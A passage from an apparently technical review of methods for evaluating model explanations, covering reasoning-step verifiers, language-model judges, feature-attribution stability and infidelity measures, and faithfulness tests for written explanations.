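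Fixed rules can replace judgment where the evidence is structured, as in a table. *VERITYGATE* (2026) uses a program to apply such rules to written descriptions of structured data. Three people rated 25of its cases and agreed with one another 74% of the time on average, but less often with the program. *VERITYGATE* treats this as an argument for the program, which always gives the same verdict on the same case. But a program can make the same mistake every time, so its consistency doesn't show that the raters were wrong.

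### False premises and invalid inferences

Explanations with several steps can also go wrong in how their claims connect. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that puts the population of Texas at 39.53 million and California's at 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The conclusion follows, but the figure for Texas is false. *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) quotes the opposite error, in which a model correctly stated that the Moon is a moon and Earth is a planet, then concluded that both are planets. A method that checks each claim separately would reject both conclusions without showing that the first comes from a false figure and the second from a faulty inference.

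Lee and Hockenmaier sort the measures for such reasoning by four criteria: groundedness, validity, coherence and utility. A step is valid if it contains no errors of inference or calculation, coherent if earlier steps supply what it needs, and useful if it helps to reach the correct answer. The false population figure is a failure of groundedness if the evidence includes the correct figure, and the conclusion about the Moon is a failure of validity.

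Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, offer 18 scores for reasoning steps. Many of them compare numerical representations of sentences. The alignment of a step *hᵢ* with the sentences *sⱼ* of the problem is

αᵢ = [1 + maxⱼ cos(*hᵢ*, *sⱼ*)] / 2

The cosine is highest when two sentences have similar representations, so a step scores well if it resembles some sentence in the problem. Other scores use a classifier to estimate the probability that two sentences contradict each other. Golovneva and colleagues define a factuality error as a mismatch with the problem rather than with the world. B and C both mention mushrooms, and neither contradicts the question, so these scores give little reason to prefer B. A few of the other scores use a reference explanation, and these could be higher for B if the reference mentioned cold.

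ReCEval tests inferences more directly. It divides each step into premises and a conclusion, and a classifier estimates the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. A second score measures whether the conclusion contradicts the problem or earlier conclusions. A third uses V-information to measure how much a step helps to predict the model's answer, given the earlier steps. On each measure, the chain's score is that of its weakest step.

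The step "A refrigerator removes all oxygen, so microbes that need oxygen can't grow there" should pass the entailment test because its conclusion follows from its premise. Nothing in the question contradicts the premise. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the input or the earlier steps contain the knowledge needed to judge a step.

Both teams compared their scores with human judgments using Somers' D. This is the share of pairs that a score puts in the same order as people do, minus the share that it puts in the opposite order. Prasad and colleagues report these values for model-written reasoning about school mathematics (GSM-8K) and about passages of text (DROP):

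| Human judgment | ROSCOE, GSM-8K | ReCEval, GSM-8K | ROSCOE, DROP | ReCEval, DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Mismatch with the problem | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Logical error | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Arithmetic error | 0.44 | 0.32 | Not reported | Not reported |

A value of 0.36 means that ReCEval ordered about 68% of the pairs correctly, assuming no ties. The table shows the best of several scores for each method, so someone who had to choose a score in advance would probably do worse. Both methods did far better on errors that researchers had inserted into good reasoning, with ReCEval reaching 0.89 for invented content. ReCEval's performance also depended on splitting the steps correctly. In a related test of the entailment score, replacing the automatic split with the correct one raised the value for invented content from 0.71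 to 0.89.

Another practical problem with ROSCOE is that its scores mean different things on different data sets. Golovneva and colleagues found that a threshold for detecting repeated steps in one data set would flag almost every chain in another, including the intact ones.

### REVEAL

Jacovi and colleagues built a data set called REVEAL to test separately how well verifiers detect false premises and invalid inferences. Annotators labelled each step as introducing a fact, drawing an inference or doing both. For facts, they looked for support in up to three Wikipedia paragraphs. For inferences, they assumed all the stated facts were true, so the conclusion about Texas counts as correct.

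Five annotators judged each step, with moderate agreement (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences). Jacovi and colleagues moved the 18% of answers with the least agreement into a separate set. This made the remaining labels more reliable, but probably also made the test easier. The main set contains 1,002 answers with 3,360 steps.

In 77.3% of these answers, at least one factual step lacked full support, while only 18.5% contained an invalid inference. Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 of the unsupported steps by hand and found that 19 were false and 21 were true, so counting every unsupported step as false would have been wrong slightly more than half the time. Most of the true steps needed background knowledge that the paragraphs didn't contain, such as which football teams play in La Liga, and in six cases the search had returned irrelevant paragraphs.

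The table gives the macro-F1 scores of several verifiers on REVEAL. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each label, then averages those scores with equal weight. A perfect score is 100.

| Verifier | Does the evidence support the step? | Does the step follow? | Is the whole answer correct? One judgment | Is the whole answer correct? Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
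| T5 entailment classifier | 88.4 | 47.3 | Not tested | Not tested |
| PaLM 2 | 85.9 | 77.6 | 61.9 | 76.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 85.1 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| GPT-3 | 81.4 | 59.4 | 35.6 | 71.9 |

The T5 classifier was the best at checking facts but the worst at checking inferences, so a model that checks facts well may still check reasoning poorly. The other verifiers judged whole answers much better when they checked each step first. All of these models are several generations old, and current ones would probably score higher.

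### Newer checks of reasoning

Lee and Hockenmaier describe newer benchmarks such as PRMBench, which covers nine kinds of error in mathematical reasoning, including contradictions and missing premises. They also warn that developers often train a verifier for one criterion and use it for another. Among verifiers with the same underlying model, those trained to predict whether a step leads to the right answer were much worse at finding invalid steps than those trained on validity.

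Researchers sometimes also evaluate verifiers by whether they help select correct final answers. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), choosing the best-rated of 40 reasoning chains gave the right answer 12.6 percentage points more often than choosing one at random, but only 1.4 points more often than choosing the chain that was most predictable to the language model. Even a large gain would show only that the ratings help select chains with correct answers, and the steps in those chains could still be false.

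Long reasoning traces are also difficult to check because they may contain false steps that the model later corrects. Lee and Hockenmaier point out that existing measures would penalise these steps despite the corrections.

A program can check some steps of an explanation without a judge. Nwadike and colleagues list several such checks, including recalculating arithmetic, verifying a formal proof and repeating an AI agent's calls to software tools. These are the most reliable checks available, but they don't work for some claims, such as those about mushrooms.

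### Language models as judges

For most explanations, a language model has to judge the claims. How it gets its evidence makes a large difference. Min and colleagues had ChatGPT estimate the FActScores of the three systems, first from memory and then with passages retrieved from Wikipedia:

| Biographies by | Human annotators | ChatGPT from memory | ChatGPT with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5 | 82.1 | 47.6 |
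| ChatGPT | 58.3 | 90.1 | 65.1 |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5 | 74.8 | 72.3 |

When judging from memory, ChatGPT greatly overrated the accuracy of its own biographies and rated the most accurate system lowest. It overrated InstructGPT's biographies even more, so favouring its own text can't be the main cause. Perhaps the two models, both from the same company, tended to treat the same false statements as plausible. When given passages to read, ChatGPT ranked the systems correctly, though it still erred mostly by accepting false claims.

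Min and colleagues report an error below 2% for their best automatic method, but this figure is the difference between the method's average score and the human average. A judge that accepts ten false claims and rejects ten true ones would have an error of zero by this measure. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than a smaller model, even though the smaller model's averages were closer to the human ones for two of the three systems. A verifier's accuracy on single claims is therefore a better guide to whether it can tell if a particular explanation is true.

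Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Averaging Bias*, the manual review failed to confirm 11 of the 20 errors that five judges had agreed on. The judges may all have misread the source or received a badly split claim.

A judge's rating does not always measure truth. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* also has Qwen3-235B rate the "misleadingness" of each rationale, but this rating measures how well the rationale agrees with the correct label, "real" or "fake". If a rationale rejects a false rumour because "the police chief denied it on television", it should get a good rating even if there was no such broadcast, because it agrees with the label "fake". A rationale that contains only true statements but wrongly concludes "real" should get a bad rating.

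Agreement with the label is a reasonable stand-in when wrong verdicts and false reasons occur together, as they often did in Guo and colleagues' study of Chinese rumours. The published ratings fit this pattern. On both data sets with ratings, gpt-oss-120b had the lowest accuracy and the highest misleadingness of the models compared. But the rating can't identify false reasons for right verdicts. B and C would both score well, because both support "refrigerator".

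Qwen3-235B was also one of the three models that wrote the rationales for training. If those rationales contained a false claim that it had learned, it would be unlikely to mark the same claim as false when judging. A judge from another developer would reduce this risk but not remove it, since different models are trained on many of the same websites. Requiring the judge to read evidence is a better safeguard.

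### Where outside evidence runs out

Even a perfect judge depends on what the search finds. One of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities. Wikipedia didn't mention any donations, but he may well have made some. If a claim about a major film role were missing from Wikipedia, that would be better evidence against it, because Wikipedia normally lists such roles. An evaluator can label contradicted and unsupported claims separately, but verifiers do worse at this. On REVEAL, the best score for checking facts fell from 88.4 to 70.7 when verifiers had to make this distinction.

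Sources can also disagree. Min and colleagues found that one part of Wikipedia listed a single award for a director while another mentioned several. They advise against using FActScore where facts are debatable or sources frequently conflict. In such cases, an evaluator could report which sources support the claim instead of a single verdict, though this leaves the reader to decide between them.

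A set of true claims can still mislead by what it omits. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that describes her exclusion from the succession but never explains how she became queen. An omission can also make an explanation dangerous. "An airtight jar keeps out oxygen, which many spoilage bacteria need" is true, but it leaves out that the botulism bacterium grows without oxygen. An evaluator can't find such omissions by checking the stated claims. That would take a list of what a good explanation has to mention, and someone would have to decide what belongs on it.

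Common-sense claims pose the opposite problem, because they may be too obvious for anyone to have written down. An encyclopedia is unlikely to state that people don't usually have a race track in their yard. Causal claims are hard to check even when there is plenty of evidence. Cold preserves mushrooms in several ways, so the research that supports B doesn't by itself show how much of the extra shelf life comes from slowing microbes.

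No outside source can confirm or refute a claim about the model itself. Claim D, "The word 'fresh' in the question triggered the answer", is true by assumption, but a search would find nothing to support it. FActScore would count it as unsupported or discard it as irrelevant. To test it, an evaluator has to change the question and see how the model responds.

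## How much should a feature attribution change when the input changes?

Changing the input can also test a feature attribution, provided that the evaluator knows how much the attribution should change. Researchers use the word "sensitivity" for three different requirements:

- **Stability:** the attribution should stay the same when nothing that matters to the model has changed.
- **Responsiveness:** the attribution should change when the model's reasons change.
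- **The sensitivity axiom:** if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature, and the model gives the two different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero number.

The axiom concerns a single attribution, so a stable method can still violate it. Suppose a model computes min(*x*, 1). With a baseline of 0, an input of 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the axiom requires *x* to receive a nonzero attribution. But the output is flat above 1, so the gradient is 0 at 2, and also at 1.9 and 2.1. Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because it adds up the gradients between the baseline and the input, which gives *x* an attribution of 1.

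### A correct attribution can jump

Suppose a lender scores couples by the higher of their two incomes:

f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)

When the incomes are 1.00 and 0.99, a tiny raise for the first partner increases the score and a tiny raise for the second does not, so the gradient is (1, 0). If the second partner's income rises to 1.01, the gradient becomes (0, 1). The two inputs are 0.02 apart and the scores 0.01 apart, but the gradients are √2 (about 1.41) apart. Both gradients are correct. A method that still returned (1, 0) after the raise would look more stable, but it would wrongly indicate that a little more income for the second partner makes no difference to the score.

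An explanation that returned (1, 0) for every couple would be perfectly stable but wrong whenever the second partner earned more. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh et al., 2019) notes that a constant explanation always gets the best possible stability score.

### Measuring the largest change

In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed measuring stability with a local Lipschitz constant, the largest change in the attribution per unit of change in the input. If Φ(x) is the attribution for input x, and x′ is any input within a radius r of x, the measure is

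L(x) = maximum over x′ of ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. Between the two couples, the ratio is 1.41/0.02, or about 71, and it grows without limit as pairs of inputs get closer to the tie. Many ordinary neural networks have the same problem, because they consist of linear pieces and their gradient jumps where two pieces meet.

Yeh and colleagues avoid it by leaving out the division. Their measure, Max Sensitivity, is

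SENS_MAX(x) = maximum over x′ of ‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖

This measure is finite as long as the attributions are. For the lender's gradient, it is 1.41 if the radius is large enough to reach the tie, and 0 otherwise. Neither measure accounts for whether a change in the model's behavior was justified.

### Infidelity

Yeh and colleagues pair Max Sensitivity with a second measure, infidelity, which a constant explanation can't satisfy so easily. It tests whether an attribution predicts how the output responds to perturbations. For a perturbation I, which the evaluator subtracts from the input,

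INFD(x) = average over I of [I · Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

The first term is the fall in the output that the attribution predicts, and the term in round brackets is the actual fall. Suppose the evaluator removes the first income, the second or both, with equal probability, for the couple earning 1.00 and 0.99:

| Income removed | Actual fall in score | Predicted by the gradient (1, 0) | Predicted by an even split (0.5, 0.5) |
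|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| Both | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| **Infidelity** | | **0.33** | **0.16** |

The gradient has twice the infidelity of the even split because it doesn't reflect that the second income would almost fully replace the first. If the perturbations were too small to reach the tie, the gradient would predict every change exactly, and the even split would be wrong.

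Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods each have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of perturbation. For tiny changes to single features, the best attribution is the gradient. For setting single features to zero, it is occlusion, which measures how much the output falls as a result. For a particular weighting of feature subsets, it is Shapley values. Low infidelity therefore shows that an attribution captures how the output responds to the chosen perturbations, and the choice of perturbations largely determines which method scores best.

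A small experiment by Yeh and colleagues shows how much a suitable choice of perturbation can help. They trained two models to distinguish birds from frogs. Each input was half photograph and half caption, and one model relied on the photograph, the other on the caption. Sixteen people saw attributions and guessed which half each model used. They were right 47% of the time with the gradient and 53% with Integrated Gradients, no better than chance, but 88% with an attribution built to have the lowest infidelity for removing either half. Each figure comes from only 32 guesses, and the perturbation exactly matched the question people were asked.

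An unsuitable choice of perturbation can make infidelity useless as a measure. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on models that read scanned documents, using random noise as the perturbation. Infidelity was nearly identical for 11 of the methods and had no positive correlation with any other metric.

### When smoothing helps

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an input. If the noise changes each of the couple's incomes by up to 0.2, the average gradient is about (0.52, 0.48) before the raise and (0.48, 0.52) after it. Smoothing reduces the distance between the two attributions from 1.41 to 0.07. It also reduces the infidelity for removing incomes to about the value for the even split, so here the more stable attribution also describes the effect of removing incomes more accurately.

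Yeh and colleagues prove two results about such averages. The Max Sensitivity of a smoothed explanation is at most the average Max Sensitivity of the original explanation over the neighbourhood. The result for infidelity needs more conditions:

INFD(smoothed) ≤ [C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁)] × average INFD of the original nearby

C₁ is small when the model's response to perturbations varies little across the neighbourhood relative to the size of the explanation's errors. C₂ is at most 1, and it is small when the errors at neighbouring points have opposite signs and cancel out. The bound guarantees an improvement on the neighbourhood's average only if C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁. If C₁ is 0.04, for example, C₂ must be below 0.6.

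The theorem requires C₁ to be below 0.25, not just at most 1/√2 as printed. At 0.25 the formula divides by zero, and above that it gives a negative upper limit for an average of squares, which can't be negative. Both constants are worst cases over all inputs, so they would be hard to calculate for a real network.

The experiments are more useful in practice. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and two collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each figure is an average over 50 images:

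| Data set and attribution | Max Sensitivity, original | Max Sensitivity, smoothed | Infidelity, original | Infidelity, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.22 | 2.75 | 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient × input | 1.15 | 1.15 | 15.99 | 13.94 |
| ImageNet, gradient × input | 1.16 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Smoothing clearly improved both measures on the digits. On CIFAR-10 it left the sensitivity of this attribution unchanged, and on ImageNet it barely affected infidelity. The ImageNet results show that fidelity doesn't require stability. An attribution that Yeh and colleagues designed for the removal of square patches had the lowest infidelity (0.04) and the highest Max Sensitivity (1.33).

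Too much smoothing can make an attribution less faithful to the model. When Yeh and colleagues widened the neighbourhood on MNIST, sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell at first and then rose. In the lender's model, if a couple has incomes of 5 and 1, only the first income affects the output under any realistic small change. Averaging over an enormous neighbourhood would still give the second income almost half of the attribution.

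### Same prediction, different attribution

The best-known evidence of instability comes from deliberate attacks. In 2019, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed that imperceptible changes to an image can substantially alter its gradient-based attribution. The attacker searches for a nearby input that keeps the predicted class but has an attribution as different as possible from the original. Researchers then measure how much the attribution changed with feature agreement or a rank correlation.

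These attacks matter to anyone who relies on a heat map, because whoever supplies the image can influence the map. But they don't show that the altered attribution is wrong. Under a rule that approves every couple with a score above 0.9, both couples in the example get a loan, yet their gradients are opposite, and both are correct.

Also in 2019, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues published a test that removes this ambiguity. They shift every input by a constant and adjust the model to compensate, so the model's behaviour can't change. Converting temperatures from Celsius to kelvin is one such shift, because it adds 273.15 to every reading. Suppose a model rates the risk that mushrooms spoil as twice the storage temperature in degrees Celsius, which gives 10 at 5 °C. The adjusted model for kelvin computes 2 × (temperature − 273.15), which still gives 10 at 278.15 K.

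The gradient is 2 in both versions. Gradient × input, a popular method that multiplies the gradient by the input, gives 10 in Celsius but about 556 in kelvin. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 changes in the same way, because 0 K is much colder than 0 °C. Setting the baseline to 273.15 K brings the attribution back to 10. For Integrated Gradients, the test therefore mainly reveals a careless choice of baseline, whereas gradient × input has no baseline to correct.

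### Allowing for changes in the model

An attribution may change because the model relies on different features for the new input. One way to account for this is to compare the change in the attribution with the change in the model's internal representation or output. In 2022, Agarwal and colleagues proposed three relative stability measures, which divide the change in the attribution by the change in the input, the internal representation or the output. Their formulas use proportional changes, but plain distances are enough to show how the measures differ for the two couples. We assume here that the internal representation is a pair of numbers that records which income is higher.

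| Change in the model or input | Size | Change in the gradient (1.41) divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.02 | 71 |
| Output | 0.01 | 141 |
| Internal representation, from (1, 0) to (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |

Only the comparison with the internal representation shows that the gradient's jump was justified. But it requires access to the model's internals, and a large network has many layers to choose from. A layer that fluctuates a lot would also make almost any attribution look stable, since a large denominator produces a low score.

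Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, instead use the model's output to judge whether an attribution should change. Like Herrewijnen and colleagues, they object that inputs that look alike to a person may differ for the model. In their example, the model misclassified about half of the copies with random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% at 0.06. An attribution ought to change when the model's answer does, so a test that includes misclassified copies will penalise good methods too.

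Their measure, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), counts two inputs as similar only if they are close to each other and the model gives the original class nearly the same score for both:

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ

OSR is the average distance between the attributions of such inputs. To find these inputs, Kiourti and colleagues train a separate image generator for each original image. They tested the measure on digits, small photographs and chest X-rays. For each data set, they trained one accurate model and one poor one, with accuracies of 99.1% and 69.0% on the digits. They conclude that OSR measures the robustness of attributions better than existing metrics do.

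The method follows the definition less closely than it seems to. As printed, the generator's training formula penalises images whose score has fallen by less than δ, which pushes the scores apart instead of keeping them close. Kiourti and colleagues also set δ high and rely on a separate term to preserve the predicted class, so in practice "similar output" may mean little more than "same class". Even a strict version would count the two couples as similar, because their scores differ by only 0.01, and would penalise the gradient even though it is correct.

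An attribution method's sensitivity score probably also depends on the model. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with one trained to resist small perturbations, and found that Max Sensitivity for the same gradient-based method fell from 2.32 to 0.21. A model that behaves more smoothly has smoother gradients, and a faithful attribution should reflect that.

### When a small change flips the prediction

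*Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (Manna and Sett, 2024) tests for responsiveness instead of stability. Manna and Sett look for small changes to a text that change the model's answer, and expect a faithful attribution to change as well. One attack replaces words with similar ones, another alters spellings, and a third changes details such as names, places and numbers. The third seldom fooled the models, so its results rest on fewer examples. Manna and Sett kept an altered text only if the model was at least 70% confident in its new answer.

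They then compare the rankings of the words before and after the change:

d = 1 − (τ + 1)/2

Here τ is a rank correlation that can handle lists with different words. Identical rankings give 0, unrelated ones 0.5 and exactly reversed ones 1. The table shows the average distances for the language model BERT on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, and AG News, which has four news topics:

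| Method | SST-2, words replaced | SST-2, spellings altered | AG News, words replaced | AG News, spellings altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients × input | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

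Manna and Sett conclude that the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients are not sensitive enough. Tests that delete important words ranked the methods differently. On SST-2, they placed the plain gradient fourth of six methods, ahead of gradient × input, while adversarial sensitivity placed it last.

The high scores on SST-2 may simply result from the task having only two classes. Each attribution explains the predicted class, so when the prediction flips from positive to negative, a word that counted for the old answer now counts against the new one. An explainer could look up each word in a fixed list of positive and negative words and reverse all the signs when the prediction changes. If the altered text kept almost all of its words, this explainer would score close to 1 without examining the model's reasoning. AG News has four topics, so a new answer doesn't simply reverse the signs,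 and every method except the gradient does score lower there.

Manna and Sett present the test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, arguing that different outputs must come from different reasoning. That argument fails near a threshold. If a lender approves every score of at least 10, an applicant who moves from 9.99 to 10.01 gets a different answer for the same reasons. In a linear model, the gradient is identical on both sides, as it should be. The confidence requirement excludes some borderline cases, but a model can also become confident very quickly on either side of a threshold.

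Stability tests have the opposite weakness. Manna and Sett cite experiments by Ju and colleagues in which attributions may have changed because the model's reasoning did. In either test, an evaluator who knows only the input and output can't tell whether the reasoning stayed the same.

### Radius, distance and sampling

Even when the formula is agreed, the result can depend on practical settings, such as how the size of an input change is measured. Suppose again that a couple has incomes of 1.00 and 0.99, and that each income may change by up to 0.006. The incomes could then become 0.994 and 0.996, which flips the gradient, so Max Sensitivity is 1.41. If instead the straight-line distance between the inputs may be at most 0.006, Max Sensitivity is 0, because making the incomes equal requires a distance of about 0.007.

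The sensitivity estimate is also uncertain because software usually looks for the maximum by trying random perturbations, and it can miss the worst one. In the version where each income may change by 0.006, only one in 72 of the permitted inputs lies beyond the tie. About half the time, fifty random samples would include none of these inputs, and the evaluator would report a sensitivity of 0 instead of 1.41.

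Yeh and colleagues also used 50 samples, but for images with hundreds or thousands of pixels, each of which could change by up to 0.1. A deliberate search can change an attribution much more than the worst of 50 random samples, so a good score under random noise is little evidence that the attribution would withstand attacks like those of Ghorbani and colleagues.

Testing more samples takes longer because each one needs a new attribution. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) introduces a variant of Integrated Gradients that takes about 319 seconds per image on one large network. At that speed, testing a single image with 50 perturbations would take almost four and a half hours.

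Random noise can also produce inputs that the model would never receive in use, and the model's behaviour on them may be irrelevant. Kiourti and colleagues describe an alternative that uses only nearby training examples with the same predicted class. These are real inputs, but few may be close enough to the original to count as small changes. Kiourti and colleagues add that the training data may not match what the model has learned. Their own generator doesn't fully solve the problem of unrealistic inputs, because it learns only from copies of a single image.

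### One name, several formulas

Two papers from 2026 report Max Sensitivity and cite Yeh and colleagues for it, but they calculate it differently. Martino and Tschiatschek first scale each attribution to a length of 1 and then measure the largest relative change. Saifullah and colleagues use the function in the Captum software library, which divides the change by the length of the original attribution and does not scale the new one. Yeh and colleagues' definition includes no scaling, though they scaled attributions to a length of 1 in their experiments.

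The choice matters whenever an attribution grows or shrinks. Take an attribution of (3, 4), and compare what happens if both numbers double with what happens if they trade places:

| New attribution | Original definition | Captum's formula | Both scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | 1.41 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Under the original definition and Captum's formula, doubling is a larger change than the swap. If both attributions are first scaled to a length of 1, doubling no longer counts as a change, and only the swap does. This scaling suits users interested in the relative importance of features, but it hides a difference that matters to users who want to know how many points each feature added to a score.

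The inconsistency also appears within Yeh and colleagues' paper. Gradient × input has a Max Sensitivity of 0.56 in the main results on MNIST, but 2.32 in an appendix for the same method and data set. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the appendix figure can't come from attributions scaled to length 1. The fall from 2.32 to 0.21 after robust training is therefore better evidence that robust training lowers sensitivity than of how much it does so.

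The 2026 papers also differ in what they perturb and how they summarize the scores. Martino and Tschiatschek add uniform noise to photographs and report the median over 64 images for each network. Saifullah and colleagues perturb the page images and the numerical representations of words and their positions, average the scores for each data set, and then rank the methods. Scores from the two papers therefore can't be compared with each other, although the rankings within each paper are still meaningful.

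In those rankings, Martino and Tschiatschek's method was more stable than Integrated Gradients on two networks and less stable on four. In Saifullah and colleagues' comparison, the two most robust methods measured importance from the model's attention weights, the numbers it uses to combine information from different parts of the input. Integrated Gradients came third. But on one collection of scanned documents, one of the two attention methods placed up to 80% of the most important features in the page image, while Integrated Gradients placed most of them in the text. At least one of these stable methods must therefore be misleading about what the model relied on.

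## How do written explanations respond to changed inputs?

Measures such as Max Sensitivity can calculate the distance between two feature attributions because these are lists of numbers, but there is no such natural distance between two pieces of text. A common substitute is the cosine similarity of their word counts, which is 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. By this measure, "Cold slows the microbes that spoil mushrooms" has a similarity of 0.86 to "Cold feeds the microbes that spoil mushrooms", although their meanings are opposite. The first sentence has a similarity of 0 to "Spoilage bacteria grow less at low temperatures", although the reason is nearly the same.

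A language model judge would probably handle both comparisons better. But even a perfect measure of how much an explanation changed can't show whether it should have changed.

### When should an explanation change?

That depends on whether the perturbation changed the meaning of the question and whether it changed the model's answer. A faithful explanation should respond as follows:

| | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |
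|---|---|---|
| **The meaning stays the same** | Give the same reason, perhaps in other words | Reveal that the wording made the difference |
| **The meaning changes** | Keep the reason, unless it involved the changed detail | Identify the change that mattered |

The left column applies when the model reached the same answer in the same way. If the model reached it in a different way, the explanation should change too.

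Suppose a model answers "refrigerator" to the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" only because of the word "fresh". Replacing "fresh" with "unspoiled" barely changes the meaning, but the model may then answer "cupboard". A faithful explanation would have to be something like "The question lacked the word 'fresh', which would have triggered 'refrigerator'." A model trained to write plausible reasons would more likely produce "A cupboard is dark and dry, which keeps mushrooms unspoiled", which would hide from the user that a synonym had changed the answer.

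If the model still answers "refrigerator" for some other reason, explanation D, which cites the word "fresh", is no longer true and has to change. Explanation B, about cold and microbes, could stay the same. B would therefore score higher on a stability test, even though it never gave the model's reason for its answer.

### The same question in other words

Paraphrasing a question often changes a model's answer. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks. They discarded paraphrases that were too close to the original wording or failed either of two automatic checks for equivalent meaning. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 question pairs and judged 92% to 98% of them equivalent in meaning, depending on the benchmark.

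Faghih and colleagues then gave the questions to 13 models, with random sampling switched off so that any change in the answer came from the wording. Accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, even though many results changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For example, Qwen3 1.7B had the same accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, whether they used the original questions or the majority result across paraphrases, but the two results differed for 23% of the questions. In the worst case, a model's results conflicted in over 47% of the sets of equivalent questions.

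These figures probably understate how often the answers changed, because two different wrong answers both count as "incorrect". Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally more consistent. None of the 13 models is among today's strongest, which may do better.

The study examined only answers, but its findings also matter for comparing explanations across paraphrases. Suppose that two models' explanations have a similarity of 0.9 when the answer stays the same and 0.3 when it changes. If the first model changes its answer on 5% of paraphrases and the second on 30%, their average similarities are 0.87 and 0.72. The second model's explanations look less stable only because its answers change more often. An evaluator should therefore compare answers first, then analyse explanations separately for paraphrases that changed the answer and those that did not.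 A new reason is suspicious when the answer stayed the same, as is repeating the old reason when the answer changed.

### Inserting a word

When a paraphrase changes the answer, it is hard to tell which of its many altered words was responsible. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, avoid this problem with a test that only inserts text:

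1. Record the model's answer to the original input.
2. Insert a word or short phrase and ask again.
3. If the answer changes, check whether the new explanation contains any of the inserted words.
4. If it contains none of them, count the explanation as unfaithful.

In one example, a model read about a man in a black suit and had to judge whether the description implied or contradicted the sentence "A tall person in a suit." It answered "neutral", meaning neither. When the sentence was changed to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answered "contradiction", which makes sense because the suit was black. But its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", didn't mention the color.

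Atanasova and colleagues tested four ways of training T5 to give answers and explain them. They changed the inputs using two methods. One inserted random adjectives and adverbs, and the other inserted words chosen by another T5 model, which they had trained to find words that would change the answer. Each method tried four candidates at each of four positions. The table combines the results of both methods and shows the least faithful version of T5 on each data set. In ComVE, the task is to pick which of two sentences violates common sense.

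| Data set | Inputs where an insertion changed the answer | Share of those with an unfaithful explanation | Share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67% | 55% | 37% |
| CoS-E | 67% | 88% | 59% |
| ComVE | 62% | 84% | 52% |

Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading the last column as an overall rate of unfaithfulness, partly because trying more insertions could raise the figures. Suppose five insertions change a model's answer to a question, and its explanations omit the inserted word 10% of the time. If a single omission counts as a failure on that question, the model will fail on about 41% of such questions.

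The inserted word may also have changed the model's prediction indirectly. If "blue" made the model give more weight to "tall", an explanation that mentions "tall" is partly right. Atanasova and colleagues assume that such cases are rare, but leave this for others to investigate.

They also propose a test in the opposite direction, which builds a new input from the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. For instance, a model answered "neutral" and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When given just "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it answered that the second followed from the first. On ComVE, between 23% and 40% of explanations failed this test, depending on the version of T5.

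### Taking the size of the effect into account

A model can pass the insertion test by repeating its entire input as the explanation, because the inserted word will always be there. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) points out this loophole. It also notes that the test may count an insertion as decisive when it moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51%, but as having no effect when it moves the probability from 1% to 49%.

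Their Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) measures how far all the probabilities moved. If P(y) and P′(y) are the probabilities of answer *y* before and after the insertion, the total variation distance is

TVD = ½ Σ |P(y) − P′(y)|

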